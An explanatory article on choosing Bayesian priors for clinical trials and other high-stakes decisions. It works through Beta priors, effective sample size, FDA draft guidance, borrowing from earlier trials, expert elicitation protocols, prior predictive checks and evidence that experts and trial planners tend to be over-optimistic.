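# Choosing priors for Bayesian models in high-stakes settings: when to encode domain knowledge and when to use a non-Bayesian method

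## What does a prior do to a result?

Bayesian statistics is a way of drawing conclusions from data that describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity, such as the share of patients a drug would help, with a probability distribution. The analyst begins with a prior, the distribution given to the unknown before the data at hand come in. To this the analyst adds a likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the distribution of the unknown once the data are in. In words, the posterior probability of a value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if that value were true. As a formula, with θ for the unknown and y for the data:

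$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the terms the same way in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

Non-Bayesian statistics, usually called frequentist, uses no prior. It treats θ as fixed and assigns probabilities only to data. Most confirmatory drug trials use this approach.

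### A response rate, worked through

Suppose a company wants to know the response rate of a new drug, meaning the share of patients who improve on it. Experience with similar drugs suggests about 30%, and the company's statisticians decide to give that experience as much weight as data from ten patients. They express this as a Beta(3,7) prior distribution. The Beta family suits proportions because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and its two numbers act like counts, here three imaginary responders and seven imaginary non-responders. The mean of this prior is 0.30, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.07 and 0.60.

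The company treats 20 patients and 12 respond, a raw rate of 0.60. If each patient responds independently with the same probability θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ¹²(1−θ)⁸. The prior is proportional to θ²(1−θ)⁶. Their product, θ¹⁴(1−θ)¹⁴, is a Beta(15,15) distribution. In practice nobody needs the algebra: the 12 responders join the 3 and the 8 non-responders join the 7. The posterior mean is 0.50, a weighted average of the prior mean and the raw rate:

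$$\frac{3+12}{10+20} \;=\; \frac{10}{30}\times 0.30 \;+\; \frac{20}{30}\times 0.60 \;=\; 0.50$$

The 95% credible interval, a range that contains the unknown with 95% probability under the posterior, runs from 0.33 to 0.67.

Now suppose the trial has 200 patients, of whom 120 respond. The raw rate is still 0.60 and the prior still counts for ten patients, but its share of the weight falls from a third to about a twentieth. The posterior mean is about 0.59, with a credible interval from 0.52 to 0.65. The prior moves the estimate by little more than one percentage point, compared with ten in the small trial.

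### How many patients a prior is worth

The "ten patients" in this example is the prior's effective sample size, the number of real observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a Beta(a,b) prior on a response rate, it is a + b. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula and the equivalents for other simple models. Doctors can use the effective sample size to judge whether a prior is too strong without having to think about Beta distributions. For example, a prior worth ten patients is strong when the data come from only 20.

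A prior's effective sample size is harder to calculate outside the simple models. Neuenschwander and colleagues examine a trial of secukinumab, an antibody, in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The investigators put 24 patients on the drug and only 6 on placebo, because they had results from 513 placebo patients in eight earlier trials. But the placebo response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, and a new trial could easily have a rate anywhere in that range, so the prior built from them was worth only 36 to 38 patients by the method the paper recommends. One older method gave 26, and another gave 57 or 91 for two nearly identical approximations of the same prior. The recommended method passes a test that the older ones fail: after N further patients, the expected effective sample size should be the prior's own plus N. Because the methods can differ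 this much, anyone who quotes an effective sample size should name the method used to calculate it.

Effective sample size also measures only a prior's weight, not its accuracy, so a prior with an effective sample size of 50 patients may pull the result toward a wrong value as strongly as data from 50 patients would. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) covers a Beta(a, b) prior with mean 0.5 when the true rate is 0.7, and there the damage grows as a + b grows.

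Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect as well as the number of people. *The prior can generally only be understood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) re-examines a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.3 points. Known differences in the sex ratio between large groups of people are around half a point or less. A prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.2. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a survey would need roughly 130,000 respondents to match the information in that prior.

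### Two kinds of guarantee

In the 20-patient example, the existing treatment helps 40% of those who take it. The company will declare its drug better if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds 40% is above 0.95. With the Beta(3,7) prior and 12 responders, that probability is 0.86, so the drug fails. With a Beta(1,1) prior, which gives every rate equal weight, it is 0.96, so the drug passes on the same data.

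We can also look at how such a rule would behave over many trials. Its type I error rate is the probability that it declares an effect when there is none, which here means the drug's true rate is 40%. Its power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, here a true rate of 60%.

| Prior | Posterior probability that the rate exceeds 40%, after 12 of 20 respond | Responders needed to pass | Type I error rate | Power |
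|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,7) | 0.86 | 14 of 20 | 0.7% | 25% |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.96 | 12 of 20 | 5.7% | 60% |

The pessimistic prior cuts false alarms by a factor of about nine but misses three of every four good drugs. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many good drugs there are, which the two error rates don't measure.

Type I error rate, power and coverage are frequentist quantities. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated use, and a 95% confidence interval comes from a method with 95% coverage. For 12 responders in 20, a standard exact method gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.81. The guarantee applies to the method. If the assumptions about the data hold, at least 95% of the intervals it produces will contain the true response rate, whatever that rate is. Conformal prediction, which puts error bars on individual predictions, has a similar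 guarantee.

The credible interval has a different guarantee. If response rates vary from drug to drug as Beta(3,7) describes, then 95% of credible intervals, averaged over those drugs, will contain the true rate. Coverage for any single drug may be far from 95%. With 20 patients and this prior, it is 99% if the true rate is 30%, 87% if it is 60%, and 41% if it is 80%. A Bayesian probability depends on the model and the prior being right, but it is what people want to know, which is how likely the drug is to work given these results.

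In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found that participants often misread a confidence interval as a range that probably holds the true value. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, points out that this reading is approximately correct for the ordinary interval (estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) if the prior is close to flat around the estimate, so the reading amounts to assuming such a prior. In the sex-ratio survey, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 14.5 points, and giving that range a 95% probability means ignoring what demographers know about births.

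"False positive" also means something different in the two approaches. In a frequentist trial, a drug that does not work conventionally has a 2.5% chance of passing, which is the one-sided type I error rate. If 10 of every 100 drugs entering trials work and power is 80%, then 8 working drugs and about 2 ineffective ones pass, so roughly 22% of the successes are false. A patient would care about the 22%, which depends on a prior, the assumption that 10 of every 100 drugs work.

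FDA's draft allows both approaches. A company can tune its Bayesian decision rule to meet the usual type I error rate. FDA considers this suitable when the prior carries no outside information or when Bayesian methods serve mainly to run a complicated design. Alternatively, the company and FDA can agree to interpret the posterior probability directly, in which case the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft more as a demand for justification than as permission. On this reading, a company needs explicit success criteria, thoughtful priors, and an advance check of how the design would perform.

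### The likelihood is a choice too

Analysts choose the likelihood as well as the prior, though critics of Bayesian methods tend to focus on the prior. The calculation above treated the 20 patients as exchangeable, which means that their order and labels carry no information. Under FDA's definition, seeing the outcomes without the names would not help you guess which outcome belonged to which patient. That is plausible for similar patients in one trial arm, but not for two groups of cancer patients if only one group's tumours carry the molecule that the drug attacks.

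Exchangeability alone does not make patients independent either. If the 20 patients came from four clinics, five from each, and outcomes within a clinic had a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction for clustered data would give them about as much information as 11 independent patients. The posterior mean would then fall from 0.50 to about 0.46 with the same prior. Gelman and colleagues point out more generally that priors and likelihoods are both approximations, and that the effect of one depends on the other.

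Non-Bayesian methods depend on the same kind of judgement. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that every method of inference depends on assumptions about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present. A confidence interval loses its coverage if the analyst ran five analyses and published the most striking. In *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making*, Brownstein, Louis and colleagues (2019), who include both Bayesians and frequentists, agree that choosing a model, an estimator or a test statistic takes expert judgement in either school. Still, a frequentist has no prior to get wrong, and with 20 patients a wrong prior can change the result a lot.

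### What makes a setting high-stakes

If data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, almost any sensible prior will do. The choice gets hard when several conditions combine, most obviously sparse data. The FDA warns that a trial is more sensitive to its prior when the sample is small, or when the results are analyzed early, before much data has come in. Rare harms are an extreme case. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 300 (the chance of seeing none is about 74%), so the estimate of the risk that matters most depends mainly on the prior.

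A prior's effect on a decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the two are seldom equally bad. If approving a useless drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the regulator minimizes expected loss by approving only when the probability that the drug works is above 19/20, or 0.95. The example uses this threshold, and the two priors give probabilities on either side of it, 0.86 and 0.96. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.50 and both priors would lead to approval. When one error is much worse than the other, the decision depends on the tail of the distribution, where a modest difference between priors can reverse it. For a fatal disease with no treatment, rejecting a drug that works may be the worse error.

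A bad prior is more dangerous when the decision can't be undone. The main remedy is more data, as the step from 20 patients to 200 showed, but more data help only if someone can still act on them. A regulator can withdraw a drug, though this doesn't undo the harm it has already done. An engineer has fewer ways to correct a bridge's foundations after setting them too shallow.

Finally, high-stakes decisions usually have a reviewer, such as a regulator, a safety board, or sometimes a court. The reviewer may suspect that whoever chose the prior had an interest in the outcome. The FDA therefore asks companies to fix the prior before the trial, to describe each source they used and each one they left out, and to show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors. A Beta(3,7) prior is easy to inspect in this way, because a reviewer can ask where the three responders and seven non-responders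 came from.

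## How is domain knowledge turned into a prior?

The Beta(3,7) prior came from "experience with similar drugs", and its two numbers were easy to choose because the unknown was a plain proportion. But turning knowledge into numbers is usually most of the work of choosing a prior. The technique depends on whether the knowledge is a physical limit, a set of earlier results or expert judgement.

### Limits from physics or logic

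Some knowledge is close to certain. A response rate lies between 0 and 1, a mass cannot be negative, and a steel beam does not become safer as the load on it grows. An analyst encodes a bound by choosing a distribution with no probability beyond it, such as a Beta distribution for a rate or a half-normal (the right half of a bell curve) for a quantity that must be positive. For the beam, the analyst can treat two things as unknown: the failure risk at the lightest load and the increase in risk from each load to the next. If the prior allows only positive increases, every curve the model can produce rises with the load.

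A hard limit does damage if it is wrong, because a value given zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data show. An analyst whose prior rules out harm from a drug will never find harm, however many patients die. If a limit is very likely but not certain to hold, it is safer to leave a little probability beyond it.

Limits are easiest to state for a quantity that means something outside the model. *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the weight of a star as an example and contrasts it with the parameters of social science models, which often have no meaning elsewhere. Where scientists understand the mechanism, they can specify more than limits. The FDA cites two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, whose makers used earlier studies to model how the drugs act, then entered children's baseline measurements to predict how those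 children would respond.

### Earlier trials of the same treatment

For the placebo group of a new trial, the obvious source is the placebo groups of old ones. Adding up all the old patients would treat them as if they had been in the new trial, which ignores real differences between trials. The meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior allows for these differences. The analyst assumes that each earlier trial j has its own true rate θⱼ, usually on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of responders divided by non-responders), and that these rates vary around a common mean:

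$$\theta_1, \dots, \theta_J,\ \theta_{\text{new}} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Here μ is the average over trials and τ is the between-trial standard deviation. The analyst fits this model to the earlier trials to get a distribution for μ and τ, then uses the resulting prediction of θ for a new trial as the prior.

The between-trial variation limits how much the old data can be worth. Even if thousands of earlier trials pinned down μ exactly, the new trial's rate would still vary around it with variance τ². One patient contributes information of about p(1−p) on the log-odds scale, where p is the response rate, so the prior can never be worth more than about

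$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\tau^2\, p(1-p)}$$

patients. Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, work through the eight placebo groups behind the secukinumab trial, where the overall response rate was about 25%. Their median estimate of τ is 0.355, which gives a ceiling of about 42 patients. But the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.04 to 0.87. At 0.87 the ceiling is about 7 patients, and at 0.04 most of the 513 old patients would count in full. Eight trials are too few to settle this, so the prior for τ itself matters. Weber and colleagues use a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1, and they warn that with fewer than five trials the choice is crucial.

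The investigators summarised the old placebo data as a Beta(11,32) prior, equivalent to 43 patients (11 + 32). In the trial, 15 of 24 patients responded on the drug and 1 of 6 on placebo. The posterior for the placebo response rate is Beta(12,37), with a mean of 0.24. Because 43 of the 49 patients' worth of information in that posterior came from the old trials, the comparison depended heavily on the new placebo patients being like the old ones. Weber and colleagues recommend mixing a vague component into the prior in case they are not.

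The choice of trials can bias the prior before any modelling starts. FDA wants companies to set the inclusion rules before they search for trials, and to consider how recent each trial is and whether standard care has changed since. It also suggests that companies choose the borrowing method before they see the trials' results.

The same model works inside a single trial, where statisticians call it a hierarchical model. FDA's example is a cardiovascular trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, which estimated the effect separately for Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world. Each region's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 5 points overall but by 12 points in one region, where the standard error is 6, and the true effects differ between regions with a standard deviation of 3. The region's own result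 gets a weight of 3²/(3² + 6²) = 0.2, so its estimate is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 points. Nobody had to state a prior for that region, because it came from the other regions' data. The method assumes that the regions are exchangeable, so it is a poor choice if there was a reason beforehand to expect this region to do better.

### Large databases of past trials

An analyst with no closely related trials can still look at how large treatment effects usually are. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, took the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of health-care reviews. For each trial they recorded the estimated effect b and its standard error s. An ordinary significance test uses the ratio z = b/s, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the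 5% level.

They wanted the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratio β/s, where β is the true effect, which nobody observes. But if the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, z is this ratio plus random noise with a variance of 1. So they fitted a mixture of four bell curves centred on zero to the 23,747 z-values and subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve. The result is a prior for the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical trial.

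By this estimate, the median trial had only 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect, although most trials aim for 80% or 90%. Van Zwet and colleagues think the sample-size calculations are mostly fine and that many treatments work less well than their developers hoped. When power is low, the trials that reach significance tend to have been lucky, and a just-significant estimate typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Van Zwet and colleagues propose replacing the estimate with the effect's posterior mean under the new prior. With their published mixture, a just-significant improvement of 10 points becomes about 6.3.

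Van Zwet and colleagues expect both Bayesians and frequentists to object that a given trial may not belong with the tens of thousands in the database. The choice of comparison group matters. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the same idea to 178 placebo comparisons from phase 3 trials, which a drug reaches only after doing well in earlier trials. With this group, a just-significant estimate shrinks by a factor of only 1.15, so the 10 points become 8.7. This is probably the better comparison for a phase 3 drug, but it is much less precise because it uses 178 trials rather than 23,747. Van Zwet and colleagues offer their analysis of the larger database as a supplement to other analyses, and suggest that someone with good reason to be optimistic could treat it as a lower bound on the probability of success.

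### Asking experts

Many rare diseases and new technologies have no earlier trials to pool, so the available knowledge is expert judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning that judgement into a probability distribution. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compares five protocols for health-care decisions. The best known in clinical trials is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The protocols differ mainly in how they combine experts' judgements, and their earlier steps are similar.

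The organisers first choose the experts. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises writing down the selection criteria in advance and preferring people with no part in the trial. It also suggests recording why anyone declines, since the doctors keenest to take part may hold the strongest views. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) recommends 10 to 20 experts. For the Sheffield method, the European Food Safety Authority recommends no more than six to eight, according to its assessment *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* describes a looser approach for SPEEDY, a trial run through ambulance stations, in which the statisticians questioned two experts who were both co-leads of the trial. The two declined to estimate how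 much patient recruitment would vary between stations, because they thought staff numbers would be a better guide.

The organisers then give the experts a dossier of the published evidence, some training in probability and a practice question, such as predicting tomorrow's midday temperature. They also warn the experts about common biases in judgement. The systematic review *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reports a worry that experts given a dossier will treat the exercise as a test and try to match the published figures. Other researchers think that preparation reduces bias, and Morgan and colleagues consider training essential. Whatever is in the dossier becomes part of the prior, so the analysts must not count it again as data.

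Questions for experts should be about things they have seen. A doctor can say how many of 20 similar patients would recover on standard care, but probably can't judge the standard deviation of a log-odds ratio. Morgan and colleagues cite evidence that experts are bad at stating standard deviations. The statistician then has to work back from the answers to the parameters. Bockting and Bürkner's (2025) software package *elicito* does this by simulation. It tries a prior, simulates outcomes from it, compares them with the expert's answers and adjusts the prior until the two agree. Several priors may fit the same answers equally well, so Bockting and Bürkner repeat the search from different starting points and go through the resulting priors with the expert. If some look implausible, the expert has to answer more questions.

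There are two common ways to ask experts about uncertainty. In the quantile method, the expert names the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, then the points that split each half again or the ends of a wide range. In the bins-and-chips method, the facilitator divides the possible values into bins and the expert distributes, say, 20 chips among them, each worth 5% of the probability. Experts find the chips intuitive, but Morgan and colleagues point out that the facilitator's choice of range and bins can influence the answer, and that the quantile method is less prone to this problem. In the IDEA protocol, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

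*Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (Ouyang, Eng and colleagues, 2024) infers priors from experts' best guesses, without asking how uncertain they are. Ten clinicians estimated how much stroke patients' walking distance had changed over a year of usual care. Each gave one best guess without any data and one for each of 15 imaginary results, such as a gain of 30 metres among 10 patients or among 100. The less a clinician's guess moved toward an imaginary result of a given sample size, the stronger the inferred prior. In the first round, the priors' standard deviations ranged from 0.2 metres to 118.6. The smallest would mean the clinician was nearly certain that almost nothing had changed, and the largest probably came from a clinician who had misunderstood the task. The team showed each clinician where their answers were inconsistent, and the seven who sent in revised answers were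 much more consistent.

### From an expert's answers to a distribution

Suppose an oncologist thinks about a new cancer drug in terms of the hazard ratio, the risk of death at any given moment on the drug divided by the risk on standard treatment. The oncologist's median is 0.80, meaning 20% lower risk, with a 95% probability that the truth lies between 0.60 and 1.07. Ratios are awkward to model directly, but their logarithms often follow a bell curve. The logarithms of 0.60, 0.80 and 1.07 are −0.51, −0.22 and 0.07. The middle value is halfway between the other two, so a normal distribution fits. Its mean is −0.22, and since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, its standard deviation is

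$$\frac{0.07 - (-0.51)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.147$$

If the three logarithms had not been evenly spaced, the statistician would have needed a skewed distribution or another conversation with the oncologist.

In a trial that assigns equal numbers to each treatment, the variance of the estimated log hazard ratio is about 4/d, where d is the number of deaths. Setting 4/d equal to 0.147² gives d ≈ 185, so the oncologist's opinion carries as much information as a trial in which 185 people died. If one patient in five dies during follow-up, that trial would need more than 900 patients. Few people who give a range of 0.60 to 1.07 realise they are claiming to know this much. Jiang and colleagues recommend showing experts the effective sample size of their answers, so that they can widen the range if the number surprises them.

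It also shows how much the prior could affect a real trial. Say the trial records 100 deaths and an estimated hazard ratio of 0.70. The table compares the oncologist's prior with a flat prior and a sceptical prior. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect and here has the same weight as the oncologist's, 185 deaths.

| Prior for the hazard ratio | Posterior hazard ratio (95% credible interval) | Probability that the drug lowers the risk |
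|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log scale | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) | 96% |
| Oncologist's, centred on 0.80 | 0.76 (0.61 to 0.96) | 99% |
| Sceptical, centred on 1.00 | 0.88 (0.70 to 1.11) | 85% |

The sceptical prior assigns about a 6% probability to a hazard ratio below 0.80. The FDA says such a prior may suit a drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed, or one that is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement on existing treatment. It notes that using sceptical priors has not been standard practice in drug development.

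Sceptical priors are also useful in trials with early looks at the data, because they make it harder for a lucky streak among the first patients to stop the trial for success. An enthusiastic prior, centred on a benefit as the oncologist's is, makes it harder for an unlucky streak to stop the trial because the drug seems useless. If the trial stops for success only when the sceptic is convinced, and for failure only when the enthusiast gives up, both sides have some reason to accept the decision.

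### Combining several experts

One oncologist could be badly wrong, so most elicitations use several experts, whose answers will differ. SHELF combines them by discussion. The experts first give their judgements privately, then explain them to one another. A facilitator then asks the group to agree on a distribution that reflects how a "rational impartial observer" would judge the matter after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. This need not be the average of their own views. In the study behind *Pain score distribution*, surgeons used this procedure to predict pain after two kinds of elbow replacement. They settled on median scores of 14 and 17 out of 50, close enough that a randomised trial would be unlikely to find a difference in pain. The main danger of group discussion is that a confident or senior person can dominate it. The group may also fail to agree.

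Cooke's method takes a weighted average of the experts' answers, giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. The weights therefore depend on accuracy instead of reputation, and Morgan and colleagues say that the method typically produces informative priors. It assumes that people who are good at the test questions are also good at the real one. It also needs test questions close to the topic, which Jiang and colleagues consider hard to find for rare diseases. IDEA lets the experts discuss their first answers, has them answer again in private, and then averages the second answers with equal weights. When the experts disagree, the averaged distribution is wide. This reflects their disagreement, but the prior may then add little information to a small trial.

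*Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* (Noor, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how the steps fit together in an elicitation for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the gut. It covers patients with fistulas, abnormal tunnels that form near the anus, for whom there has been only one adequately sized trial of a drug. The researchers sent eleven gastroenterologists a training video and a questionnaire, then brought them to London in November 2024 to judge seven therapies. The experts reviewed the published evidence, and each then went through their answers privately with a statistician, who redrew the curves on a screen as the answers changed. They started with placebo and intravenous infliximab, the treatment they knew best, and judged the other six therapies in random order in case earlier answers influenced later ones. After a group discussion, they could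 change their answers once more. The organisers then locked the answers, and the group worked towards a consensus.

Some experts did change their minds, because they had misread a question, came to understand probability curves better, or learned of evidence they had missed. The group voted on the placebo prior and settled on a Beta(2.16, 7.57) distribution for the chance of remission after a year, with a mean of 0.22 and 90% of its probability between 0.05 and 0.46. By the a + b formula, it carries as much information as about ten patients. The priors for the drugs were much vaguer. Infliximab had a mean of 0.58 and a 90% interval of 0.09 to 0.96, and upadacitinib, a newer pill, had a mean of 0.44 and an interval of 0.05 to 0.90. Noor and colleagues estimate that the upadacitinib prior is equivalent to 5 or 22 patients, depending on how variable the outcome is. At the remission rates the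 experts expected, 22% on placebo and 44% on the drug, the usual formula for a log-odds ratio gives about 7 patients in total. The paper suggests that its placebo prior might reduce or even remove the need for placebo groups in future trials, but a prior equivalent to about ten patients is weak support for that.

### Checking a prior by simulating data from it

Even a careful group can agree on a distribution whose consequences it would reject. The prior predictive check reveals these by simulating data from the prior alone. The analyst draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a data set from the likelihood with that θ, and repeats this many times. The simulated data follow the distribution

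$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

and experts can look at them without knowing any statistics. For complicated data, *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) sets out a version with an easily understood summary, such as an average. The experts agree on a plausible range for the summary before the analyst simulates anything, which makes it harder to excuse a strange result afterwards.

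In the Crohn's example, the analyst would draw a remission rate from the Beta(2.16, 7.57) prior, simulate 20 placebo patients with that rate, and count the remissions. In about 7 of every 100 simulated groups nobody goes into remission, and in another 7 at least half the patients do. A gastroenterologist could then judge whether half of a placebo group could plausibly be free of fistula symptoms after a year. Noor and colleagues describe high certainty that the placebo rate was between 0.05 and 0.30, yet a quarter of the consensus prior's probability lies above 0.30. The group may have widened the prior deliberately to allow for its own errors. If not, a table of simulated placebo groups would have quickly revealed the problem.

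Checking priors by simulating data from them matters even more when a model has many parameters, because priors that look reasonable individually can together produce absurd data. *PriorWeaver* (2025) presents a tool that lets analysts sketch the data they expect, derives priors from the sketch, and then plots data simulated from those priors beside the sketch. In a model of income, the plot might show people with negative incomes, a problem that would be hard to notice from the priors alone.

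### How often do analysts use these methods?

Formal elicitation is still rare. In October 2024, Morgan and colleagues searched three databases for studies that elicited priors for treatment effects, or for how far to borrow from other data, in clinical trials. They found 41 publications with enough detail, the earliest from 1996. This is probably an undercount, because they could access only 251 of the 366 records their search returned. More than half of the 41 used some version of SHELF, but many skipped parts of it. Only 22 of the 41 reported training their experts (12 of the 14 on rare diseases and 10 of the other 27), and only one reported comparing several fitted distributions, which SHELF recommends. Jiang and colleagues list five rare-disease trials that used elicitation, and none followed a standard protocol.

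Looking at statistics more broadly, Mikkola and colleagues think that only a tiny share of the people who regularly fit probabilistic models use elicitation software. They blame methods that work only for particular models, tools that don't connect to the software analysts already use, and a lack of well-known success stories. The time required may be another reason, since Jiang and colleagues estimate that an elicitation takes two weeks to four months to prepare and another two to six weeks to carry out.

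## How accurate are the priors that experts supply?

Researchers have seldom tested experts' priors for treatment effects directly, by comparing them with what later happened. Most of the evidence on experts' accuracy comes from related tasks, such as forecasting whether a trial will succeed or answering test questions like those in Cooke's method.

### Five experts and a harmful drug

In the early 1990s a research network called the Community Programs for Clinical Research on AIDS ran the TOXO trial. It tested whether a low dose of the drug pyrimethamine would prevent toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can attack the brain, in people with immune systems badly weakened by HIV. Brownstein and colleagues describe how statisticians elicited priors from five experts during the trial, before any of them had seen results. Three were HIV clinicians, one was an AIDS epidemiologist, and one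 was a person with AIDS who did clinical research.

Each expert estimated the probability that a patient on placebo would develop toxoplasmosis or die within two years. The expert then drew a curve for the same probability on pyrimethamine, assuming the placebo estimate was correct. The statisticians converted each curve into a prior for the hazard ratio. For example, an estimate of 30% on placebo and 15% on the drug implies a hazard ratio of about 0.46, if the ratio stays constant over time.

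The experts' placebo estimates differed widely, but all five expected the drug to help. Experts C and E put all of their probability well below their placebo estimates, which practically ruled out the possibility that the drug was useless or harmful. Nobody knew much about how often untreated patients developed toxoplasmosis, so the experts reasoned from general experience and from other diseases.

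In the trial, toxoplasmosis of the brain was rare in both groups, so there was little for the drug to prevent. Patients on pyrimethamine died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.8). In December 1991 the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because of the higher death rate and because a benefit was unlikely to emerge.

The board used non-Bayesian stopping rules, so the experts' priors had no influence on the real trial. The statisticians later reran the monitoring on the same data. At each of four review dates they calculated the probability of a worthwhile benefit (a hazard ratio of 0.75 or less) and the probability of harm (a hazard ratio above 1). A flat prior gave an earlier warning of harm than an equal mixture of the five experts' priors, which needed considerably more data to overcome the experts' optimism. Any single expert's prior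 would also have delayed the warning, C's and E's the most. The mixture shifts weight towards the experts whose priors fit the data best, but that can't help much when all five are wrong in the same direction.

Brownstein and colleagues think these priors were probably too optimistic for monitoring a real trial. They see one possible benefit in continuing until the enthusiasts are convinced: doctors might then act on the result sooner. But patients would have stayed on a harmful drug for longer. If pyrimethamine had worked, the same priors would have stopped the trial earlier than a flat prior. A single trial cannot show how often experts are too optimistic.

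### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, reported in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each respondent gave probabilities for three events: a statistically significant result in favour of the new treatment on the primary outcome, full recruitment, and completion on time.

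The team scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The table also shows what the investigators would have scored by quoting the historical success rate for trials in general. The area under the curve is the probability that a trial where the event happened had received a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

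| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | Brier score of the historical rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant primary outcome | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

On the primary outcome, the investigators scored no better than someone who always said 50%, even though an area under the curve of 0.76 means they had a fair idea of which trials were promising. Their optimism offset that knowledge, with forecasts about 16 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 16 points from each forecast would have lowered the score by about 0.16², to roughly 0.22. For completion dates, the same kind of correction would have cut the score from 0.52 to about 0.17, which is still worse than the score from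 quoting the historical rate. An analyst can make this correction in advance only by knowing how optimistic this kind of expert tends to be.

The exact size of the bias is uncertain because only one in six investigators replied, and the 104 trials with a known primary outcome were larger and at later phases than the trials of a sample of non-responders.

### Effects that trial planners assume

Trial protocols also record expectations, because planners have to assume an effect size to choose the number of patients. *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* compares the assumed and observed effects in 130 cancer trials run by US cooperative groups (publicly funded hospital networks) and published between 2007 and 2017. The observed effect was at least as large as the assumed one in only 9.8% of the trials, down from 17% for trials published between 1955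 and 2006. In trials without a significant benefit, the median observed hazard ratio was 1.32 times the assumed one. At that ratio, a trial planned for a hazard ratio of 0.75 would have had an observed ratio of about 0.99, or practically no effect. Almost two-thirds of the protocols gave no reason for the assumed effect size.

But Benjamin and colleagues point out that planners may assume a large effect because they know they can't recruit enough patients to detect a small one. With the usual formula, a trial needs about 380 deaths for 80% power if the hazard ratio is 0.75, and about 1,190 if it is 0.85. Planners who can only run the smaller trial have a reason to write down 0.75 whatever they believe, so an analyst shouldn't take a prior straight from a protocol.

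Clinicians outside a trial may be more sceptical than its planners. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* (Ridgeon, Bellomo and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 166 readers of a critical-care newsletter about ten large trials. Their median estimate was a 15% chance that a treatment would reduce deaths by as much as the trial's planners had assumed. But for most of the trials, individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so a prior from one or two of these clinicians could have been almost anything. The survey did not compare the answers with the trials' results.

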